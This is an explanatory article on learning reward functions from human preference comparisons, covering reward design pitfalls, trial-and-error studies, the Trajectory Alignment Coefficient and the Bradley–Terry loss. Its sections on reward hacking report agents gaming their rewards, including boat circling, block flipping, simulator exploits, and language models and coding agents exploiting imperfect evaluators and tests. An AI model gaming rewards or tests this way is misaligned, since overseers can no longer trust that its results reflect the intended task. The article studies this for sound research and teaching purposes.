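# Human preference ratings as an alternative to hand-written reward functions in machine learning

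## What is a reward function, and what takes its place when people rate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a number, the reward, as large as possible over time. The program tries different actions and shifts towards those that led to more reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that someone has labelled with the correct answer.

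A reward function is the rule that produces the reward. Traditionally, a programmer writes it. Researchers have also tried to derive it from people's preferences, by having them look at what the program does and say which behaviour they prefer. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people have seen its results in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### A robot that learns to hop

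Hopper is a simple simulated robot that researchers use as a test problem. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot, joined by three hinges, and it moves in two dimensions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, every 0.008 seconds the learning program receives an observation of eleven numbers, which give the torso's height, the angles of the four body parts, the rates at which these five values are changing, and the torso's forward speed. The program responds with an action, here three numbers between −1 and 1 that set how hard and in which direction to twist each hinge.

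The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Those numbers start out random, so at first the robot twitches and falls over. A policy can keep some randomness later too. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability. Some randomness is useful because a program that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better.

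A trajectory is the record of every observation and action as the policy runs from a standing start. A short piece of a trajectory is called a clip, or segment. A Hopper trajectory lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds, and normally ends early if the robot falls.

The standard reward function for Hopper has three parts, which the program adds up at every step:

reward = bonus for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squares of the three twists)

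Suppose the bonus is 1 per step and the reward for speed equals the speed in metres per second. The penalty for effort is at most 0.003 per step, so it hardly matters. A robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects about 1,000. One that hops steadily at 1.5 metres per second collects about 2,500. One that throws itself forward at 3 metres per second and crashes after 100 steps collects about 400, even though its reward at each of those steps was the highest of the three. This is why training aims to maximize the return, the total reward over a trajectory, rather than the reward at any single step.

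Researchers often count later rewards for less. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and define

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. Since luck affects every attempt, the goal is a policy with the highest *average* return. The training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The formula contains no instructions for hopping. It rewards upright forward movement, and hopping is what the program finds.

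### The same robot, with and without a formula

The standard reward is no help if the aim is a backflip. In 2017 researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, taught Hopper to do one by collecting human judgments, and for comparison the OpenAI team also wrote a reward function by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code, which took two hours to write. In words, it comes to this:

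reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint drive + 0.05 × backward slide)

Backward spin is how fast the torso rotates backwards. Joint drive is the twist on each hinge multiplied by the hinge's speed, so it grows when the robot pushes a joint the way it is already turning. Backward slide is how fast the body travels backwards. Somebody had to guess that these quantities mattered and then settle on 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The formula rewards spinning backwards, preferably high up and with force, but it doesn't define a backflip. The people who wrote it hoped that a flip would follow. One did, but they thought it a lot less elegant than the one that came from human judgments.

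Nobody wrote a formula for that other backflip. The robot began by acting at random. Every so often the system showed a person two clips, each a second or two long, and the person picked the one that came closer to a backflip. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward at every step. The policy trained on that reward and produced new behaviour, and the person compared more clips. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The judgement about elegance is the developers' own and concerns a single trick, so the backflip is better as an illustration than as evidence that ratings beat formulas.

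The rated robot had a reward function, but nobody wrote it by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical paper behind the experiment, describes the approach as learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. The policy still received a number at every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to increase the return. The researchers kept all but one of the algorithm settings that had worked for written rewards.

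| | Written reward | Reward learned from judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Who specifies it | A programmer | Raters: researchers, paid contractors or users |
| What that person supplies | A formula or program | Comparisons or scores of actual behaviour |
| What the reward function looks like | Readable code | The internal numbers of a neural network |
| When it takes shape | Before training | Usually during training, as judgments arrive |
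| Hopper's backflip | Two hours of writing | About 900 comparisons, in under an hour |

Rewarding the robot directly would take a person too long. Modern systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and every step needs a reward. Even for the backflip, a person would have had to watch 70 hours of mostly failed attempts. The reward model uses a small number of human judgments to estimate rewards for everything the rater doesn't watch.

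Ratings are appealing because judging behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it, and often easier than demonstrating it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider swarms of robots. An expert may know what the swarm as a whole should do without knowing what reward that implies for each robot, and can hardly act out one robot's part. The same expert can usually watch two attempts and say which went better. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about robots with many joints and inhuman bodies, whose movements are hard to demonstrate even though many people can recognise when they move well.

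Learning from ratings still involves some specification by hand. The contractors who rated clips for Christiano and colleagues first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so somebody still had to state the goal, in English instead of code. The researchers also had to modify their simulated robotics tasks slightly because the environments gave away information about the goal. For instance, if an attempt ends whenever the robot falls, that rule indicates that the robot should avoid falling.

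Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas designers can shape a reward model. This gives them more control over the result but makes the system more complicated to build.

### Being in the loop

People often describe these systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person contributes somewhere in the cycle of acting, receiving feedback and updating. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways to contribute, including shaping the reward, advising on actions and steering the program towards options worth exploring. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that in RLHF the person defines the objective and keeps refining it, whereas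 ordinary reinforcement learning fixes it ahead of time.

Outside the field, "human in the loop" often means that a person approves each output before anyone uses it. This has little in common with rating outputs to train a model. A doctor who reads every letter that a language model drafts can stop a bad one from reaching the patient, but the model will draft the next one in the same way unless somebody feeds the correction back into its training.

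A rater's choice between two clips adds to the data from which the reward model learns, and so affects what the policy does after later updates. Unlike an approver, the rater cannot block either attempt, because both have already happened, and the policy carries on without waiting for the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods of this kind, where the program does not stop for feedback and the person does not have to be present continuously. They regard this as key to making the approach practical. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A developer can truthfully say that humans were in the loop during training even when no human has checked the particular answer a user sees. A developer can use both raters and approvers, but having one is not evidence of having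 the other.

### From chat rooms to chatbots

Programs learned from people's direct rewards before they learned from people's comparisons. In 2000, users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, could reward or punish a software character called Cobot by typing commands. Hugs and spanks also counted, at a lower weight. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged 3,171 such events from 254 users over five months. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had their program build a model of the trainer's rewards and choose the moves that it predicted would earn the most. Their Tetris player was clearing more than 50 lines a game by its third game. Learning from comparisons followed in 2011 with *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, in which a robot showed a behaviour, an expert ranked it against others, and the robot tried again. A year later, Akrour and colleagues needed only a couple of dozen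 rankings to get a competent policy on two small test problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, with Atari games and much more complex simulated robots. Work on language models began in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and then for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Lambert places it between training on example answers and training with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

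### Two hopes

Someone who rewards a program and watches it change might learn how machines learn without having to program. Early experiments give some reason to take this hope seriously. For *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone recruited some trainers from outside computer science, gave them one key for approval and another for disapproval, and suggested tactics such as rewarding a move heavily when it finally appears. In another task, volunteers with a background in AI trained a simulated car three times, and the instructions told them to expect to get better at it. But getting better at training a program may not involve understanding it, and Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot's users varied greatly in how well they understood the effects of their own rewards. Christiano and colleagues count it as a strength of their later method that it works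 even when raters don't understand the algorithm. This makes raters easy to find, but it also means that the system works just as well if they learn nothing.

The more important hope is that human judgment will keep algorithms from behaving in unintended ways. OpenAI presented the backflip work as a step towards safe AI, with the aim to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions". It reasoned that a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a slightly wrong goal, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. The backflip is a limited test of this hope because anyone can see whether the robot has flipped, and OpenAI warned that the method is only as good as the rater's sense of what looks right. The case for replacing written rewards also depends on how badly they fail, and on whether a more careful programmer could have avoided the failures.

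## Why is a good reward function hard to write by hand?

The reward that expresses an aim most exactly is often easy to write but hard to learn from. If a robot has to reach a goal, a programmer can give it 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. Researchers call this reward sparse because it is almost always zero. A policy that begins with random movements may never reach the goal. Every attempt then has a return of 0, which gives the training algorithm no basis for favoring better attempts over worse ones.

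Designers therefore tend to write dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps. Hopper's standard reward is dense, and so was the hand-written formula for its backflip. Designers often make rewards dense through reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress, or for behaviour that seems likely to help, so that the program learns faster. These additions risk changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

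Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a program that moves around a grid and should reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. A plausible reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step fails, because the program can step away and back again indefinitely, receiving 1 every two moves, whereas reaching the goal would end its rewards. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal avoids this problem, because the total reward is then minus the number of steps taken.

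Shaping can be safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and for each move from a state s to a state s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. On the grid, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ at 1, a step towards the goal then adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1, so walking back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials of all the states along the way cancel, and what remains depends only on where the program started. Since the program can't change its starting point, the additions can't make a worse policy look better. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can spoil the best policy in some environments. But their method protects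 only the original reward, so if that was wrong, the shaped version is wrong too.

Designers don't seem to use this method much. Knox counted 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that used reward shaping. Knox looked closely at eight of them, and none used a recognised safe method.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to maximise the score by circling in a lagoon and knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

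Researchers at DeepMind gathered around 60 cases in which a system earned its reward without doing what its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks was difficult, so the robot flipped the red one over, which also raised its bottom face. The designers could have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but they would have had to think of this first. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to walk, exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which no one writing a reward for walking would have thought to forbid.

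The learning algorithm worked correctly in all these cases. The same search for high reward also produces solutions that people admire, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the surprise of human experts. Krakovna and colleagues place the unwanted and the admired solutions on one spectrum and write that they have no objective way to distinguish them.

Flawed rewards also appear in research on self-driving cars. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. Driving four stretches and then crashing gives a return of 3, while staying parked gives 0. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight simple checks for such errors and reports flaws in nearly all the published rewards it examined. According to Knox, seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave a higher return for a drive that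 crashes halfway than for staying parked. A car trained on one of them wouldn't necessarily crash, since arriving safely might earn more than either, but it would be too willing to risk a crash to make progress.

### Better programs, worse behaviour

A reward can also work well until the program that learns from it improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a city's COVID restrictions and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Each was a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want but matches it only in part. The researchers trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy, then scored the resulting policies on the "true" reward that the proxy had replaced.

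In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp and the policy controls some of them. The true reward was for short commutes and the proxy reward was for a high average speed, which sounds like the same goal. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it made the average commute much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

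Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of these the drop was abrupt. Past a certain size, the network switched strategies, and its proxy reward jumped while its true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning. Checking that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together wouldn't have helped much either, because they usually did, even in policies that had learned to exploit the proxy.

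The researchers built these flaws themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary designers fail. The result also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as the proxy reward was meant to encourage, but they used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, though a patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network.

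Recent results are mixed on whether more capable language models do more reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a size threshold. When an imperfect automatic evaluator supplied the reward, the hacking rate was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50 percent for models with 7 to 8 billion. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares how coding agents do on public and hidden tests, found the opposite trend. Nearly all the models did well on the public tests, and the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones, though even the strongest model's score dropped somewhat. Part of that trend may have little to do with hacking, since a weak model can fail a hidden test because it can't build the program. The two results are compatible, because a more capable model is better both at finding loopholes and at doing the job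 properly. Which effect is larger may depend on how hard the job is compared with the loophole.

### Trial and error in a grid world

Designers have no established method for choosing the numbers in a reward function. They guess, train a policy, watch what it does, edit the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way.

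The researchers tested how well this works in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the program moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only at the food, and only if the program isn't thirsty. The program has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be fed, meaning not hungry, for as many steps as possible.

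The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers:

- a, for being hungry and thirsty
- b, for being hungry but not thirsty
- c, for being fed but thirsty
- d, for being fed and not thirsty

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] counts the fed steps, which is exactly the aim. A shaped reward might also give credit for b, since a program has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They threw out rewards under which the program would obviously do best to drink forever, and tested the remaining 5,196. For each reward they trained ten programs with a standard algorithm, then changed one of the algorithm's settings and trained again, using three discount factors and two learning rates (how far the algorithm adjusts its estimates after each experience). How the rewards ranked depended heavily on these settings. On a scale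 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for instance, programs were fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 steps over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

The researchers also compared how four different algorithms ranked 107 rewards that people had written. Most of the rankings were again unrelated. In five of the six pairs of algorithms, the two had different best rewards. In the sixth pair, the plain count of fed steps was the best reward for both.

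Researchers call a reward overfitted when it suits one algorithm or group of settings but does worse than another reward elsewhere. Overfitting matters beyond the grid world because researchers often compare algorithms on a single reward. If somebody tuned that reward while using one of the algorithms, the comparison favours that algorithm.

### Thirty experts

Booth and colleagues then gave the same problem to 30 people at four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they could train as many programs as time allowed. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their program finished in the top ten.

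Any of the available algorithms could learn from a simple count of the steps on which the agent was fed, so shaping the reward was unnecessary. Even so, 97 percent of participants shaped it, and they tried about four rewards each on average.

The food and water could be in any two corners, and the reward had to work for all of these layouts. The researchers calculated the best policy for each expert's reward and checked whether it kept the program fed as much as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. The rewards that failed did not encode the task, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped, because the behaviour that earned the most reward was the wrong behaviour.

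Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which produced 138,092 fed steps over training with a standard algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which produced 1,031. The definition was fairly broad, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt clearly beat the final one under any of three standard algorithms, even if the participant had used a different one.

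### Adding up the steps

The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and 83 percent of them ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets 1. Being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two fall in between. This would work if the program chose one situation and stayed there, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode. A fairly good situation that the program can maintain indefinitely may therefore add up to more than a very good one that takes effort to reach.

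The simplest case is a reward function that gives at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, such as [−1, 1, 0.5, 1]. A program that stands at the water and drinks gets 1, the highest possible reward, at almost every step. It might get thirsty on the way to the food, so the optimal behavior is to keep drinking and never eat.

Most people would spot that. But one participant submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], in which being fed and not thirsty pays more than three times as much as drinking. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the worst case in the smaller of the two grids that the researchers used. Thirst strikes after ten steps on average, so a successful round trip looks roughly like this:

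| | Steps | Counting fed steps | The participant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst strikes | 10 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 0 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | 29 | 10 | 4 |
| **Drinking for 29 steps instead** | 29 | 0 | 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 |

Under the participant's reward, staying at the water earns more than twice as much as the trip to the food. The table even overstates the trip's reward, because the program gets thirsty before it reaches the food about three times in five. Subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers, so that drinking earns zero, wouldn't help. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so every policy would lose the same 60 points and their ranking wouldn't change.

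Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned how rewards add up. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the program at the water, yet still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. That reward function works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners, but leaves the program hungry when they are in opposite corners.

A reward function can be right for the situations its designer had in mind but wrong for others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot rewarded for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives straight through. The paper suggests that a program should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had considered. In the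 paper's simulations, a program that did this avoided the lava.

More careful programmers could have avoided these failures in Hungry Thirsty. A plain count of fed steps was a correct reward in every layout, and the algorithms could learn from it. The study is therefore better evidence that people trained in reinforcement learning misjudge how rewards add up than that nobody can write a good reward function. It also covers only one toy problem, in which the aim is easy to measure. Booth and colleagues point out that in many real tasks, specifying what counts as success is itself difficult.

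### Checking a reward against a person's judgments

Designers might catch some of these mistakes by checking a reward before they train on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better. The designer then calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and sees how often the higher return goes to the one that the person preferred:

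TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking matches the reward's, and Q is the number on which the two rankings are opposite. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgment. Without ties, TAC is P − Q divided by the number of pairs. TAC ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward function gives a successful drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options (success, parking, crash and the gamble) make six pairs. The reward matches human judgment on five pairs and contradicts it on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

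The 2025 study tested TAC on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that produced the better policy 65 percent of the time without TAC, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a chart. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with TAC alone. This was a fairly easy test for TAC, because the researchers had ranked the trajectories by the task's own measure of success, and participants could do well by simply picking the reward with the higher TAC.

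Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners work on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. The practitioners had to set eight weights for things like tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the researcher preferred. Everyone could see the return that their current reward gave each clip. Six also saw the TAC, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

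The researchers then trained programs on each participant's final reward. The programs landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average when the participant had TAC, and in 20 percent when the participant didn't. Participants with TAC rated their workload at 2.8 on average, and those without it at 4.1. But participants with TAC adjusted their numbers almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

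With so few participants, one person can change the result. Four of the five participants without TAC had a success rate of zero and the fifth reached 99 percent, so one person accounts for the group's entire 20 percent average. Success rates in the group with TAC ranged from 0 to 100 percent. That group also reported slightly more experience in reward design, although that difference could easily be chance. The difference in success between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test for improvement).

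The score didn't reliably predict success either. One reward with a TAC of 0.62 led to a landing on the pad every time, and another with 0.68 never did. One participant rewarded only a safe landing. That reward had a TAC of 0.73, but its programs landed on the pad in only 17 percent of attempts. A reward can agree fairly well with a person's judgments and still be hard to learn from, or leave out something important, such as where to land.

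Programs trained on Lunar Lander's standard hand-written reward landed on the pad every time, but most of these practitioners, all of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate, didn't find a reward as good. The comparisons that helped them check their numbers can also help a computer choose the numbers. Muslimani and colleagues then tried this because tuning by hand had taken so much work.

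## How does a person's judgment change the model?

To learn a reward function from comparisons, a computer has to turn a judgment like "this clip is better" into an adjustment of a specific size to that function. Chatbot training still uses the formula that Christiano and colleagues chose for this in 2017.

### Three processes at once

The system that taught Hopper its backflip runs three processes:

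1. The policy acts in the simulator and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a rater, who can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A training program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.

These processes run asynchronously, so the reward function keeps changing as answers arrive, while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that they expected to cope with these changes.

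At the start there is no sensible reward model and no sensible behaviour to judge. For the Atari games, the researchers first collected 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy. They trained the reward model on these before the policy began to learn, because an untrained reward model might teach it something bad that it could not unlearn. For the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from the random policy. After that the questions became rarer. The planned rate after T frames of robot training was proportional to

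2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it fell to half after two million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. Many early questions give the policy a usable reward to begin with, and the later ones keep the reward model up to date as the policy finds new behaviour.

### From two totals to a probability

The reward model gives a number to each step, but the rater judges a whole clip. To connect them, the system adds up the predicted rewards. Let R(A) be the total over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the total for clip B. The predicted chance that the rater prefers A is

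P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P(B) is 1 − P(A). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A is ahead by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it is ahead by 2, 88 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

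Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A predicted reward of 0.3 therefore means nothing by itself, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

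The formula assumes that raters give a good moment at the start of a clip the same weight as one at the end. It also assumes that every clip has a single hidden score. If a rater prefers clip A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those answers.

The probabilities can still be accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared the gaps between reward model scores with people's choices between chatbot responses. The formula's predictions were very close for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, but slightly too close to 50% when the training data also covered harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trusted these results only within the range of scores they had checked, because the model became less reliable for very high-scoring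 responses.

### The loss

Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

Σ means a sum over all the stored comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. μ (mu) represents the rater's answer. If the rater chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the rater chose B, the values are reversed. For a tie, both are ½. The system discards the pair if the rater answered "can't tell".

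When the rater picks A, the loss for that pair is −ln P(A). This is close to zero if the model gave A a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

### One judgment, worked through

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 1.0 and clip B a total of 2.0. The chance that it assigns to A is

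exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 7.389) = 0.269

or 26.9 percent. The rater picks A, so the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.31.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a total rises. It is P(A) − 1, or −0.731, for A and +0.731 for B, so raising A's total and lowering B's reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.5, A's total rises and B's falls by 0.5 × 0.731, or about 0.37.

| | Total for A | Total for B | Predicted chance of A | Loss |
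|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the judgment | 1.00 | 2.00 | 26.9% | 1.31 |
| After one step | 1.37 | 1.63 | 43.3% | 0.84 |
| After a second step | 1.65 | 1.35 | 57.4% | 0.56 |

After one step the reward model still favours B, but less strongly. A second step on the same judgment reverses the order. Real systems take many steps, storing the judgments and training on them repeatedly. In the Atari experiments, the system kept only the latest 3,000 judgments so that new ones would carry enough weight.

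The size of each step depends on how surprising the rater's answer was. The first step moved the totals by 0.37 and the second by 0.28, because A had become a less surprising choice. If the rater had called the original pair a tie, each total would have moved about 0.12 towards the other.

This example is simplified, because a training program can't change a clip's total directly. It can only adjust the numbers inside the reward model's network, which then gives different rewards to the steps in the clip. The same adjustment also changes the rewards of other clips with similar movements, including many that no rater will see. If the rater preferred A because the robot pushed off harder, the network may now give higher rewards for pushing off hard in any clip. But one comparison isn't enough to establish the reason. The robot in A may also have been leaning to the left, and the network may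 reward that instead until it is trained on comparisons that distinguish the two.

### Allowing for slips

Raters sometimes press the wrong key, even when the better clip is obvious. The plain formula makes no allowance for this, because it takes the chance of the worse clip being chosen towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. In the example, A's chance becomes

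0.9 × 26.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 29.2%

and the loss falls from 1.31 to 1.23.

The difference is small here because the clips were fairly close. Suppose instead that the totals are 0 and 10, and the rater picks the clip with 0. Under the plain formula, the probability of that choice is about 1 in 22,000, the loss is 10, and the gradient is close to its maximum of 1. With the allowance, the probability is 5 percent, the loss is 3, and the gradient is less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect on the reward model.

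This helps if the rater made a mistake. It helps less if the rater was right and the reward model was badly wrong, because the calculation is the same in both cases. Correcting the model then depends on other comparisons, where its predictions are less certain.

### Why not reward the policy directly?

The policy learns from the predicted rewards by ordinary trial and error. Once the reward model gives higher rewards for pushing off hard, attempts with a hard push tend to score higher, and the policy produces more of them. The rater then sees new clips that show how the earlier answers have changed the policy's behavior.

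Rewarding the policy by hand would have been even less practical for the Atari games than for the backflip. The policy trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips. Each clip covered 25 steps, so a rater would have needed a million comparisons to see everything once, whereas Christiano and colleagues used about 5,500. At three to five seconds per answer, a million comparisons would take between 800 and 1,400 hours for a single game.

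Even a full set of comparisons would not give the algorithm the reward it needs at each step, because each comparison is a single judgment about two clips containing 50 steps in total. Fitting the reward model to thousands of these judgments at once means it can learn which kinds of step tend to appear in the preferred clips.

### Choosing what to ask

If the rater sees less than 1 percent of the behaviour, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. For each model, they held back about 37 percent of the answers to check its predictions. They then rescaled the three rewards and trained the policy on their average.

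The system then collected ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked each reward model to predict the winner. It sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions differed most. Suppose the models give the left clip these chances of winning:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pair Y | 52% | 50% | 48% |

The average prediction is 50 percent for both pairs, but the rater would get pair X because at least one model must be seriously wrong about it, and the rater's answer will help show which. For pair Y, all three models predict close to 50 percent, and the clips may be about equally good.

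Disagreement between the models is only a rough guide to how useful a person's answer would be. If three models make the same mistake, their predictions will match, so the system won't select that comparison for a person to judge. Their predictions may also differ widely on strange behaviour that hardly matters for the task. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

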